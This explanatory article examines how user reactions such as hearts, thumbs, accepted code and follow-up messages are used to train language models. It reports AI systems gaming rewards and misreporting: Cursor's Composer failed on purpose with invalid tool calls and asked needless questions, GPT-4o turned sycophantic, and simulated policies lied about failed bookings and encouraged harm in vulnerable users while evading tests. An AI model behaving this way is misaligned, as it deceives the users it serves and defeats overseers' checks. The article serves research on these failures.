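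Nie and colleagues, another team at Meta, tried a wider range of reactions. (Their test of unanimous annotator labels appeared earlier.) They develop the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward comes from annotators who compare two replies, but they also trained classifiers to predict five things a user might do after a reply: continue the conversation within ten minutes, add a heart, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down, or write a comment.

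In a small study, the classifiers' predictions of continuing and of thumbs-up reactions agreed closely with the reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. The researchers still judged the classifiers unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning because they found four biases.

| Bias | What happens in the data | What the classifier can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users ignore an early clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer | Long answers are better than questions |
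| End-of-conversation praise | Users give a thumbs-up as they leave, when replies are full of thanks and good wishes | Flattery and farewells are good |
| Differing ratios | Good labels outnumber bad ones by more in some uses, such as romantic role-play or image generation, than in others | To recognise the use instead of judging the reply |
| Earlier-turn sentiment | Reactions reflect how the whole conversation has gone | To score the mood of earlier messages |

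Delayed feedback and end-of-conversation praise match what happened to follow-up questions and goodbyes in Meta AI, although that was a different product with thumbs buttons. Nie and colleagues link the praise to the flattery problem that OpenAI reported in ChatGPT.

The other two biases make a classifier look better than it is. If 90% of the thumbs in romantic role-play are up, compared with 50% in image generation, a classifier can predict many labels correctly just by recognising role-play, much as Jung and colleagues' example classifier could rate all code as bad. But during training, the policy generates several replies to the same message. A score based on the type of conversation or the user's earlier mood is the same for all these replies, so it cannot train the policy to produce the better ones. A policy could also raise such a score by steering users towards role-play, though the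 paper does not report that this happened.

A model can also pick up bad habits from sources other than the labels. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. An unwanted phrase becoming more common in training is therefore weak evidence by itself that the labels favoured it. The evidence that heart reactions made "bye" more common is stronger, because "bye" was already linked to hearts in the training data and its use increased with the weight on P[Love].

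### Version 12

The character models went through 15 versions. The researchers cite the failure of version 12, from November 2024, as one reason to keep user signals out of reinforcement learning. Before each release, they measured how often a reward model preferred the new version's replies to the old version's. Then they tested the new version on users for a week and measured engagement breadth (how regularly people used the product) and engagement depth (how active those users were).

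| Version | Win rate, reward model for user conversations | Win rate, reward model for internal conversations | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

According to the reward model for user conversations, version 12 was the largest improvement of any release, but depth fell and breadth did not measurably change. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning had overfitted the policy to this reward model, pushing it towards replies that the model overrated. The fall in the other win rate suggests that the improvement was not real.

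The paper does not show that user reactions caused this failure. Both reward models in the table learned from annotators' preference comparisons, and "user" refers only to where the conversations came from. The paper says in one place that its reward combined annotators' preferences with predicted user signals, but it never says that version 12's reward included those signals. It also mentions heavy emoji use in version 12, yet its figures put emojis in 16.7% of that version's replies, fewer than the 20.2% in version 10. The failure is good evidence that a policy can exploit a learned reward, even one based on annotators' judgements. This gives only an indirect reason for caution about user signals, which have additional biases to exploit.

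Afterwards the researchers adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, although their own results fit the rule poorly. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded the limit and did very well. Disagreement between the two reward models is a more promising warning sign, because version 12 was the only one of the five whose internal win rate fell below 50%. But only one version clearly failed, so any threshold is partly a guess.

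### Selecting with reactions or training on them

Nie and colleagues eventually used only two of the five signals, continuing and thumbs-up, and only to help select training examples. The current models write several replies to a real user's message. The scores rank these replies, and if the best one scores high enough, it becomes a training example that the policy learns to imitate.

This limits the damage from a flawed score because selection can only choose among replies that a model has already written. Suppose 1% of replies contain a phrase that always gets the top score. If replies are sampled in groups of eight, 92.3% of groups won't contain the phrase, so at most 7.7% of the selected examples can include it. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, because the policy keeps adjusting towards the score.

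The protection weakens when the developer repeats the selection. If a new model imitated those examples perfectly and the developer selected from its replies the same way, the phrase could appear in 47% of the next set. Han and colleagues trained Meta AI by repeatedly choosing the best of four replies, and that was enough to spread the goodbyes. The annotators' preferences and evaluating each new version therefore matter as much as the decision to select.

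Selecting replies by a score and training on that score also had different effects for a mental-health chatbot called Ash. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, trained a model to make 39 predictions about 25 user behaviours, some over several time spans, and combined 26 of the predictions into one score. With simulated users, choosing the best of eight replies by this score slightly reduced complaints and disengagement, but reinforcement learning on it increased both. The training also lengthened the chatbot's average turn from 116 words to 253 without adding much of substance.

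Ash also shows that training directly on user signals can help. The researchers trained another policy on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring replies, with the usual limit on drift from a reference model. In a live test with about 6,700 users in each group, the policy raised the share of people who came back after a week by 2.6 percentage points, and users expressed more appreciation and insight. Combining many signals, some with negative weights, may have prevented any one bias from dominating. When Zhu and colleagues instead selected replies only for how often simulated users would agree with the chatbot, predicted retention still rose, but users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less.

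Meta's results show that a reward model trained on heart reactions can fairly reliably predict which of two ordinary versions of a chatbot will receive more hearts. The results are also a reason not to make hearts the main target, since the policy became less helpful and learned to say goodbye at the wrong moment even when hearts had less than a third of the total weight.

### What engagement leaves out

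Meta wrote both papers about its own products. Outsiders cannot inspect the conversations or repeat the live tests, and Meta removed the numbers from the chart behind the 0.95 correlation. The papers report embarrassing results, including the repeated goodbyes and version 12, which makes them more credible than if they reported only successes. But Meta chose which tests to publish, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome those tests measure.

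That outcome is engagement, which is different from benefit to the user. Someone may continue a conversation within ten minutes because they enjoyed the reply or because they need to correct it. A character that kept a lonely person chatting late into the night would raise both breadth and depth, whether or not the person was glad of it the next day. Neither paper measured whether users were better off.

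Measuring benefit directly is difficult, even for a company that wants to do it. Zhu and colleagues, who work on a product meant to improve mental health, considered tracking changes in users' scores on a standard depression questionnaire, but decided this was impractical at the scale they needed because surveys burden users and many people drop out. They used return visits as their long-term outcome instead, partly because the software records them automatically.

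## Labels inferred from what users do next: code suggestions and follow-up messages

Some user behaviour follows an output within seconds or minutes, so it is easier to trace to that output than a return visit a week later. For example, a programmer may accept a suggested line of code or keep typing, and a chatbot user may send a correction or change the subject. Developers can turn these actions into good-or-bad labels without asking for ratings, but they have to decide what each action means.

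### Accepting a code suggestion

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in model, Tab, that predicts the programmer's next edit. The model runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. If the editor shows the prediction, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key.

Even a perfect model could not always predict what a programmer will do next, and wrong suggestions are distracting. Cursor's Tab model therefore has to learn when to show nothing. One solution is a separate filter. A programmer who examined GitHub Copilot in 2022 found that it used a small logistic regression model to hide any suggestion scoring below 15%. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor instead trained the policy itself to withhold suggestions.

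In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. More generally, rewards of 1 − t and −t set the threshold at t. Rewards of +1 and −1 would set it at 50%, and Tab would then withhold many suggestions that programmers would have found worth seeing. (Cursor's real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.)

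The zero for silence is a baseline and doesn't mean silence was right, because when Tab shows nothing, nobody finds out whether the programmer would have accepted its prediction. Training can correct an overly cautious policy only if the policy sometimes shows suggestions in similar situations.

The training method also needs suggestions from the current version of the policy, so Cursor releases each new version to users and collects their reactions before the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the reactions takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

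The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Suppose the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 200. The new model would show 790, and if the 28% is a relative increase, programmers would accept about 202. Rejections would fall from 800 to 588, which would help programmers who find bad suggestions distracting. But a good filter on the old model could have produced the same results, so the figures don't show that the suggestions themselves improved.

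### What acceptance leaves out

Pressing Tab to accept a code suggestion shows only that it seemed worth taking at that moment. The programmer may delete it a minute later, or keep it and find a bug the next month. Unit tests would catch some of those bugs, but the programmer accepts the suggestion before anyone runs them. Some people also press Tab out of habit, or because fixing a rough draft is quicker than writing the code from scratch.

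These false-positive labels can change what the policy learns to show. Suppose programmers accept a certain kind of suggestion 40% of the time but soon delete half of those they accept. If every acceptance counts as a success, the average reward is 0.15, so the policy learns to show these suggestions. If only code that survives counts, the success rate is 20% and the average reward is −0.05, so the policy would learn to withhold them.

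Some recorded rejections are wrong too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source setup in which the editor records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or does not press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who needs 12 seconds to read a long but good suggestion, or who types the same line by hand, therefore produces a false negative.

### Cursor's coding agent

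Cursor later extended this training to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects user reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it.

In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Whether an edit stays is a better measure than whether the user accepts it, because it accounts for edits that are accepted and later deleted, although buggy code can also stay. The gains are small, and Cursor gives no margins of error. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may itself have reduced complaints.

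Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first was to write invalid tool calls, the fixed-format commands it uses to do things like read a file or run a program. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls, which amounted to giving them a reward of zero. Suppose Composer would fail at a task 80% of the time, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. Its average reward for attempting the task would be −0.6, so an invalid call would be the better choice. The zero reward for doing nothing that makes Tab selective therefore taught Composer to fail on purpose at tasks where it was likely to fail anyway. It did this until Cursor began counting invalid calls as negative examples.

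The other reward hack was harder to spot because the behaviour is often desirable. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wants questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged unnecessary ones, and Composer edited less and less. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. (Meta's training on hearts had the opposite effect, roughly halving the share of replies that ended with a question.)

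Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in live use than in simulations, because real users have work to finish and won't tolerate it. This is true only if the reward reflects what users want. In both cases it did not, so Composer could raise its reward while being less useful.

### Reading the next message

Cursor's count of dissatisfied follow-ups relies on a kind of evidence that every chatbot collects. People who get a poor answer often complain or repeat the question, and a grader can use that message to label the previous reply. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) gave a grader five categories for follow-up messages. The examples here are invented follow-ups from a user who asked about trains to Lyon.

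| Category | Example | Label for the previous reply |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases | "I meant trains from Paris to Lyon" | Bad |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, that one goes to Lille" | Bad |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong" | Bad |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure it runs on Sundays?" | Bad, but only mildly |
| Approves | "Great, thanks" | Good |

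The grader quotes the passage that contains the feedback and names its category. If no category fits, the reply gets no label.

The researchers checked the grader against 101 pieces of feedback that one of them had found by hand. The grader reported 134, of which 58 were correct. It therefore missed over 40% of the real feedback, and more than half of what it reported was not feedback by that researcher's standard. It did not confuse approval with complaints. In a million conversations, it found about 15 negative messages for every positive one, since correcting a chatbot helps the user get a better answer and thanking it does not.

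The labels accounted for only a small part of the improvement from training on them. GPT-4 preferred a model trained on approved replies to the original model 78% of the time, and KTO training with negative examples raised this to 79%. It preferred a model trained on the same number of random chatbot replies 75% of the time. The original model had not been trained to chat, so almost any chatbot replies would have helped.

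### Mixed results in 2025

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested the approach more thoroughly in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, using two public collections of real conversations: LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users mostly wanted to compare models, and WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Two of them labelled the same messages as positive, negative or no feedback with a kappa of 0.74, so people can read most follow-ups consistently.

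GPT-4o-mini did much worse, even with an improved prompt:

| Type of message | Share of the grader's labels that were right | Share of such messages it found |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 26% | 32% |
| Negative | 30% | 58% |
| No feedback | 80% | 55% |

These error rates measure how often the grader misreads a follow-up message, not how often the resulting label is wrong (the flip rate). If the grader mistakes a new question for praise, the previous reply may still have been good, in which case the label is correct. But a label based on a misread message contains little information about the reply.

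Even genuine praise can be a misleading label. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. Liu and colleagues read examples and found users praising the chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. Labeling those responses as good would train the policy to comply more often.

The researchers then trained two 7-billion-parameter models. One method applied KTO to replies the grader had labelled good or bad. For comparison, they also trained the models to imitate GPT-4o-mini's rewrites of replies that had drawn complaints. GPT-4o-mini wrote these either from the original prompt alone or after also seeing the complaint. MT-Bench has short questions, while WildBench has longer, more detailed requests from real users.

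| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO, LMSYS labels | 6.09 | 21.3 | 3.88 | −18.8 |
| KTO, WildChat labels | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| WildChat rewrites from the prompt alone | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| WildChat rewrites using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

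KTO did not help Vicuna and lowered its WildBench score. KTO training on WildChat labels helped Mistral considerably, but Mistral's scores started so low that almost any chat data could have raised them a lot. Training on replies rewritten in response to complaints improved results on short questions but worsened them on detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that this training teaches a model to guess what users want but haven't said, which is a disadvantage when users have already stated what they want in the prompt.

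### A study that found gains

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, got better results from WildChat. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, their grader classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. They told it to choose neutral when the evidence was weak, and later discarded most neutral cases. To find more positive labels, they counted relevant follow-up questions as positive engagement, a narrower version of Meta's signal for continuing a conversation.

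This left 186,000 replies, each with a score from 1 (outright rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). Their reward model acts as three good-or-bad classifiers with different cut-offs, estimating the probabilities that the score is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reward is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a reward of 2.6.

The reward model trained on user feedback was used to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama wrote eight replies to each prompt, and DPO training used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies as a pair. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. An existing reward model trained on more conventional data raised it to 60.4, so about half the gain did not depend on user feedback. When Llama wrote all its replies before training began, the average reached only 58.6.

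That last result may explain part of the difference from Liu and colleagues, who applied KTO directly to old replies from other models. Peng and colleagues also used a stronger grader and removed more doubtful labels, and no experiment has separated these possible causes.

Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a request, so the researchers had the grader look for such complaints, and it corrected only 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. With this correction, their smaller reward model scored the proper refusal higher in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% without it. On harmless requests, however, the share of cases in which the model scored the helpful answer higher fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

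### "Make it shorter"

A user might ask how vaccines work, get a 400-word explanation and reply, "Make it shorter." If the prompt had asked for two sentences, the explanation ignored an instruction and deserves a bad label. If the user liked the explanation and now wants a version for a slide, the message is a new request and isn't evidence that the explanation was bad. The user may also prefer short answers, in which case the explanation was wrong for this person but perhaps right for most others.

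A grader that treats all three cases as complaints can reverse the ranking of two replies. Suppose a detailed explanation leaves 10% of users dissatisfied, who all ask for a shorter one, and another 20% are satisfied but also ask for a shorter one because they need a second version. A brief explanation leaves 20% dissatisfied, who all ask for more detail, and nobody else asks for changes. The detailed explanation satisfies more users but gets bad labels 30% of the time, compared with 20% for the brief one.

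Reading the original prompt resolves the first case. Labelling the others neutral avoids most of the damage but discards some real complaints. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, apply a stricter test, which is whether the feedback would hold for everyone who asked the same question. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and only afterwards mentions that it should be vegan. A grader passed 47.9% of negative feedback, and a human checker agreed with 86% of its decisions.

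Even a correct "bad" label leaves out the user's reason. The same paper planted errors in good answers and asked models to fix them. A small model succeeded 49% of the time without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it. Being told only that something was wrong gave about a third of the benefit of full feedback, although the models were revising answers, not training on labels.

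The paper also argues that researchers underestimate the value of feedback because AI judges miss the improvements it produces. In real conversations where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision just 34% to 54% of the time. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because human checks agreed poorly with the automatic test of whether a problem was fixed (kappa 0.24).

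Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, keep the reason by not converting the message into a label at all. They show the policy the follow-up and measure how this changes the probability of each token in its earlier reply:

log π(token | conversation, follow-up) − log π(token | conversation)

Training makes tokens with a positive value more likely and tokens with a negative value less likely. After "make it shorter", padding should become less likely, while the essential facts should stay as likely as before. Training this way on WildChat conversations raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval 2 score from 49.3 to 51.9 without lowering its other scores. But the method does not determine whether the user was complaining, so a request from a satisfied user who wanted a second version could still train the model to give shorter first answers.

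### Coverage, delay and directness

Code suggestions give much better coverage than follow-up messages. Every suggestion shown on the screen gets a label, although withheld ones get none. A chatbot reply gets a label only if the user writes again and the message contains feedback, so users who give up and leave are missing from the data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' grader detected feedback in about 115,000 (12%) of the million LMSYS conversations, and many of those detections were probably wrong.

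A programmer usually accepts or ignores a suggestion within seconds, and Cursor can train on the result the same day. Feedback on Composer typically arrives within an hour, though Jackson and colleagues expect the wait to grow as agents take on longer tasks. A follow-up message can also arrive quickly, but the chatbot studies used stored conversations with older models, so they labeled mistakes that a newer model may no longer make.

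Acceptance is also more direct than a follow-up message because no grader has to interpret it. That removes one source of error, but users who accept code may still not benefit from it. A follow-up message can explain exactly what went wrong, if the grader understands it and the user is right. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a paper on small models that learn from their users, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and not guessing when a reaction is unclear.

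It also suggests learning from later consequences, such as a returned purchase or a cancelled booking, which can reveal faults the user could not see at first. For code, the equivalent might be a bug report weeks after the programmer accepted the suggestion. Cursor replaces its model so often that the one that wrote the code would be many versions out of date by then.

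## Labels that reward agreeable answers: the ChatGPT update of April 2025 and a simulation

A user may press thumbs-up because an answer is pleasant, before finding out whether it was right. Suppose someone who wants to quit a job and sell candles shows a chatbot a budget that leaves out rent. One reply praises the plan, and another points out the missing rent. If users prefer the praise, the flattering reply gets false-positive labels and the accurate one gets false-negative labels. These errors are systematic because they depend on how agreeable the reply is. Training on such labels encourages sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests.

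### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first and paying users followed on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

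OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies, among other qualities. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data, among other things. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

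OpenAI often tests such changes separately and then combines them, which can hide a problem of this kind. Suppose the primary reward favours the accurate reply about the candle business by 0.5 points, and each of three changes favours the flattering reply by 0.2. With any one change, the accurate reply still leads by 0.3, and with any two it leads by 0.1. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.1, although no single change looked dangerous. (The numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published the real ones.)

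The company's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a small live test, users also seemed to like the new version. That test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, so it depended on much the same reactions as the new reward. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the test too, and a more flattering model will look like an improvement.

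People who tried the model by hand came closer to finding the fault. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some of OpenAI's expert testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, but some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

### Several changes at once

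The Decoder attributed the problem to giving immediate thumbs-up signals too much influence. OpenAI was less specific. In its first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the longer post of 2 May, it called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part".

The incident therefore doesn't prove that thumbs data made ChatGPT sycophantic. To find out, OpenAI would have to train the update without the thumbs reward, train another version with the thumbs reward as the only change, and compare both with the released version. It has not published such a test, the weight of the thumbs reward, or a measurement of how much sycophancy rose.

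Even a clear effect of adding the thumbs reward would have two possible explanations. Users may have given more thumbs-up to flattering replies, in which case the labels caused the problem and the remedy is to correct or discard them. Or the new reward may have reduced the relative weight of the primary one, as almost any added signal would have done, in which case the remedy is to restore the balance between rewards.

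### What OpenAI did next

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a release even when live tests look good. It added sycophancy evaluations to its release process, planned to let volunteers try some models early, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would revise how it collects feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Measuring long-term satisfaction should help when the user notices the consequences of bad advice, such as a candle shop that cannot pay its rent, but it will help less when the user never learns that a comforting answer was false.

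For its next major model, OpenAI added a reward aimed directly at sycophancy, though it did not announce that it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the faster GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the one that reasons before answering. In early live tests, sycophancy in the faster model's replies was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

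These results suggest that a developer can train against sycophancy once it measures it. But GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the fall came from the new reward. OpenAI also does not specify whether the same grader supplied both the training reward and the test scores. If it did, some of the improvement could reflect the grader's blind spots. User reactions still affect the product through the router, which decides which GPT-5 model answers a message. OpenAI trains the router on signals that include users' preferences, how often they switch models, and measured correctness.

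OpenAI has since extended its testing to related problems. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update of 3 October 2025, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, that OpenAI says reduced inadequate replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%. The company also added evaluations for emotional reliance, built around cases that its existing models handled badly. A thumbs-up is especially hard to interpret in cases of emotional reliance, because the users who depend most on a chatbot may also be the most satisfied with it.

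### Repeated training on simulated thumbs

A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of user feedback in a way that the ChatGPT incident cannot. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran one with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and repeated the following steps:

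1. The policy talks to simulated users, whose opening situations another language model wrote in advance. There were about 128,000 of these across the whole study.
2. A language model playing the user rates the policy's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest get no label.
4. The researchers train the policy on these labels with KTO, and the updated policy returns to step 1.

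They continued until users' ratings stopped rising. The conversations covered four kinds of situation in which a user might reward a bad reply:

| Situation | What earned high ratings | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as drink or steal | Support for the wish | To encourage it and leave out the dangers |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Hiding the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
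| A user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling | The user's good experience after trying it | To play down the risks so that more users tried it |
| A user asks a politically loaded question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting model already tended to agree with users about politics, but it behaved acceptably in nearly all the other conversations, apart from some about risky choices. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of KTO and became more extreme as training continued. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considers taking medication from work and selling it. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. Problematic behaviour also increased in larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, including one with 27 billion parameters.

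The booking failures show that a label can be wrong even when the user does not want flattery. The user cannot see that the tool call failed, so they give a thumbs-up when the assistant falsely confirms the booking. A real user would discover at the airport that the booking did not exist, long after giving the label.

### When only 2% of users reward harm

Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to drink, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, while the others rewarded sound advice. The policy also received background notes describing gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

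Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The majority's labels did not prevent this because the policy can give different replies to different users, and its total reward is highest when each group gets the replies it rates highly.

This selective behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of conversations involve gameable users and the policy misbehaves in all of those and no others, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98⁵⁰). The average user rating would also look good.

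In a follow-up experiment with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users, the policy learned to target the gameable ones even when the only clue was that they liked red and the others liked blue. When both kinds of user started with identical messages, the policy had to distinguish them during the conversation and made many mistakes. In that setting, about 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with the others.

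Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Scores on two sycophancy tests and one toxicity test often barely changed after training, and with 2% gameable users the differences from the starting model disappeared. The behaviour nevertheless spread beyond the exact training situations. For example, a policy trained only on advice about risky choices also learned to lie about bookings. To detect the change, a developer would have to examine conversations like the ones used in training, which outside evaluators usually cannot do.

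### Two remedies that partly worked

The researchers first tried adding safety data to each round of training, taken from PKU-SafeRLHF or from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. This made little difference to harmful behaviour in the therapy chats, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training examples. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so the policy looked safer than it was. The researchers had split each comparison into a good and a bad label, which can add false labels, and they did not test whether this made the safety data less effective.

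As a second remedy, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini check each conversation for harm before training and discarded those it flagged, whatever rating the user had given. They tried running this check with a general instruction, with a set of written principles, and with a five-point harm scale and a strict cut-off. In another version, they used the rejected replies as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

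In the booking conversations, the veto changed how the policy misled users. The policy stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead nudged users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The researchers had told the vetoing model that the user could not see errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but it still failed to veto many of the subtler replies.

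Missed cases explain only part of the remaining harm. In therapy and political conversations, the policy still learned to behave harmfully even though the filter removed most of the problematic examples. Williams and colleagues suggest that the policy generalised from borderline examples that passed the filter. For example, a slightly too sympathetic reply to someone who wants to gamble may pass, and because it is rated highly, training pushes the policy further in the same direction.

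### How realistic the simulation was

Several features of the experiment probably exaggerate the danger. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took up a harmful habit were made to enjoy the result. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that both are unrealistic. The labels were also unusually complete and consistent, because each came from the top or bottom of a ranking of all the conversations. Most real users never press a button, and those who do may have many reasons. In the main experiments, the simulated users' ratings were the only source of reward, whereas ChatGPT's training had a primary reward that worked against the effect of user ratings, though it turned out to be too weak.

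The experiment shows that ordinary training on good-or-bad labels can lead a model to exploit a weakness in users' judgement without anyone intending it. The 2% result makes this more relevant to real products, because the problem can arise in a product with millions of users even if most of them are not vulnerable. The users were simulated, so the experiment does not show how often real users would reward encouragement to gamble or steal. The researchers did not think it would be ethical to find out by deploying these policies to real people.

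They point to a related study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to persuade real evaluators that incorrect answers were right. The stakes were lower, since the tasks were factual questions and programming. Hired evaluators should be harder to exploit individually, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer, whereas a chatbot may have pages of notes on its user. (Some users might also give feedback strategically in order to make a model harmful, which is a different problem from honest labels that reward the wrong thing.)

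### Why more labels do not help

Collecting more labels does not correct a shared liking for flattery, just as it does not correct a mistake that all raters miss. The table compares two cases in which the accurate reply about the candle budget is good and the flattering one is bad. In the first, careless users press the wrong button 40% of the time, so the accurate reply gets a thumbs-up from 60% of them and the flattering reply from 40%. In the second, users press the button they mean to, but 60% approve of the accurate reply and 75% of the flattering one. For each case, the table gives the chance that the accurate reply gets more thumbs-up than the flattering one.

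| Labels for each reply | Random error (60% v. 40%) | Shared liking for flattery (60% v. 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 17% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

A hundred labels per reply are enough to overcome random error, but if the labelers share a liking for flattery, that many labels will almost always rank the flattering reply above the accurate one. Taking a majority vote on each reply would not teach the policy to prefer accuracy either, because it would label both replies good.

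Training then turns a 15-point difference in approval into a much larger difference in behaviour. A reward model trained as a classifier on enough of these labels gives each reply a score r such that σ(r) equals its approval rate. The scores are about 0.41 for the accurate reply and 1.10 for the flattering one, a difference of 0.69, which is the natural logarithm of 2. With the usual drift penalty, weighted by β, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of flattering by

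e^(0.69/β) = 2^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model writes the flattering reply 20% of the time. The best policy writes it 33% of the time with β = 1 and 50% of the time with β = 0.5. With β = 0.1, the share rises to 99.6%, although 60% of users were happy with the accurate reply. More labels would only make the estimate of 0.69 more precise.

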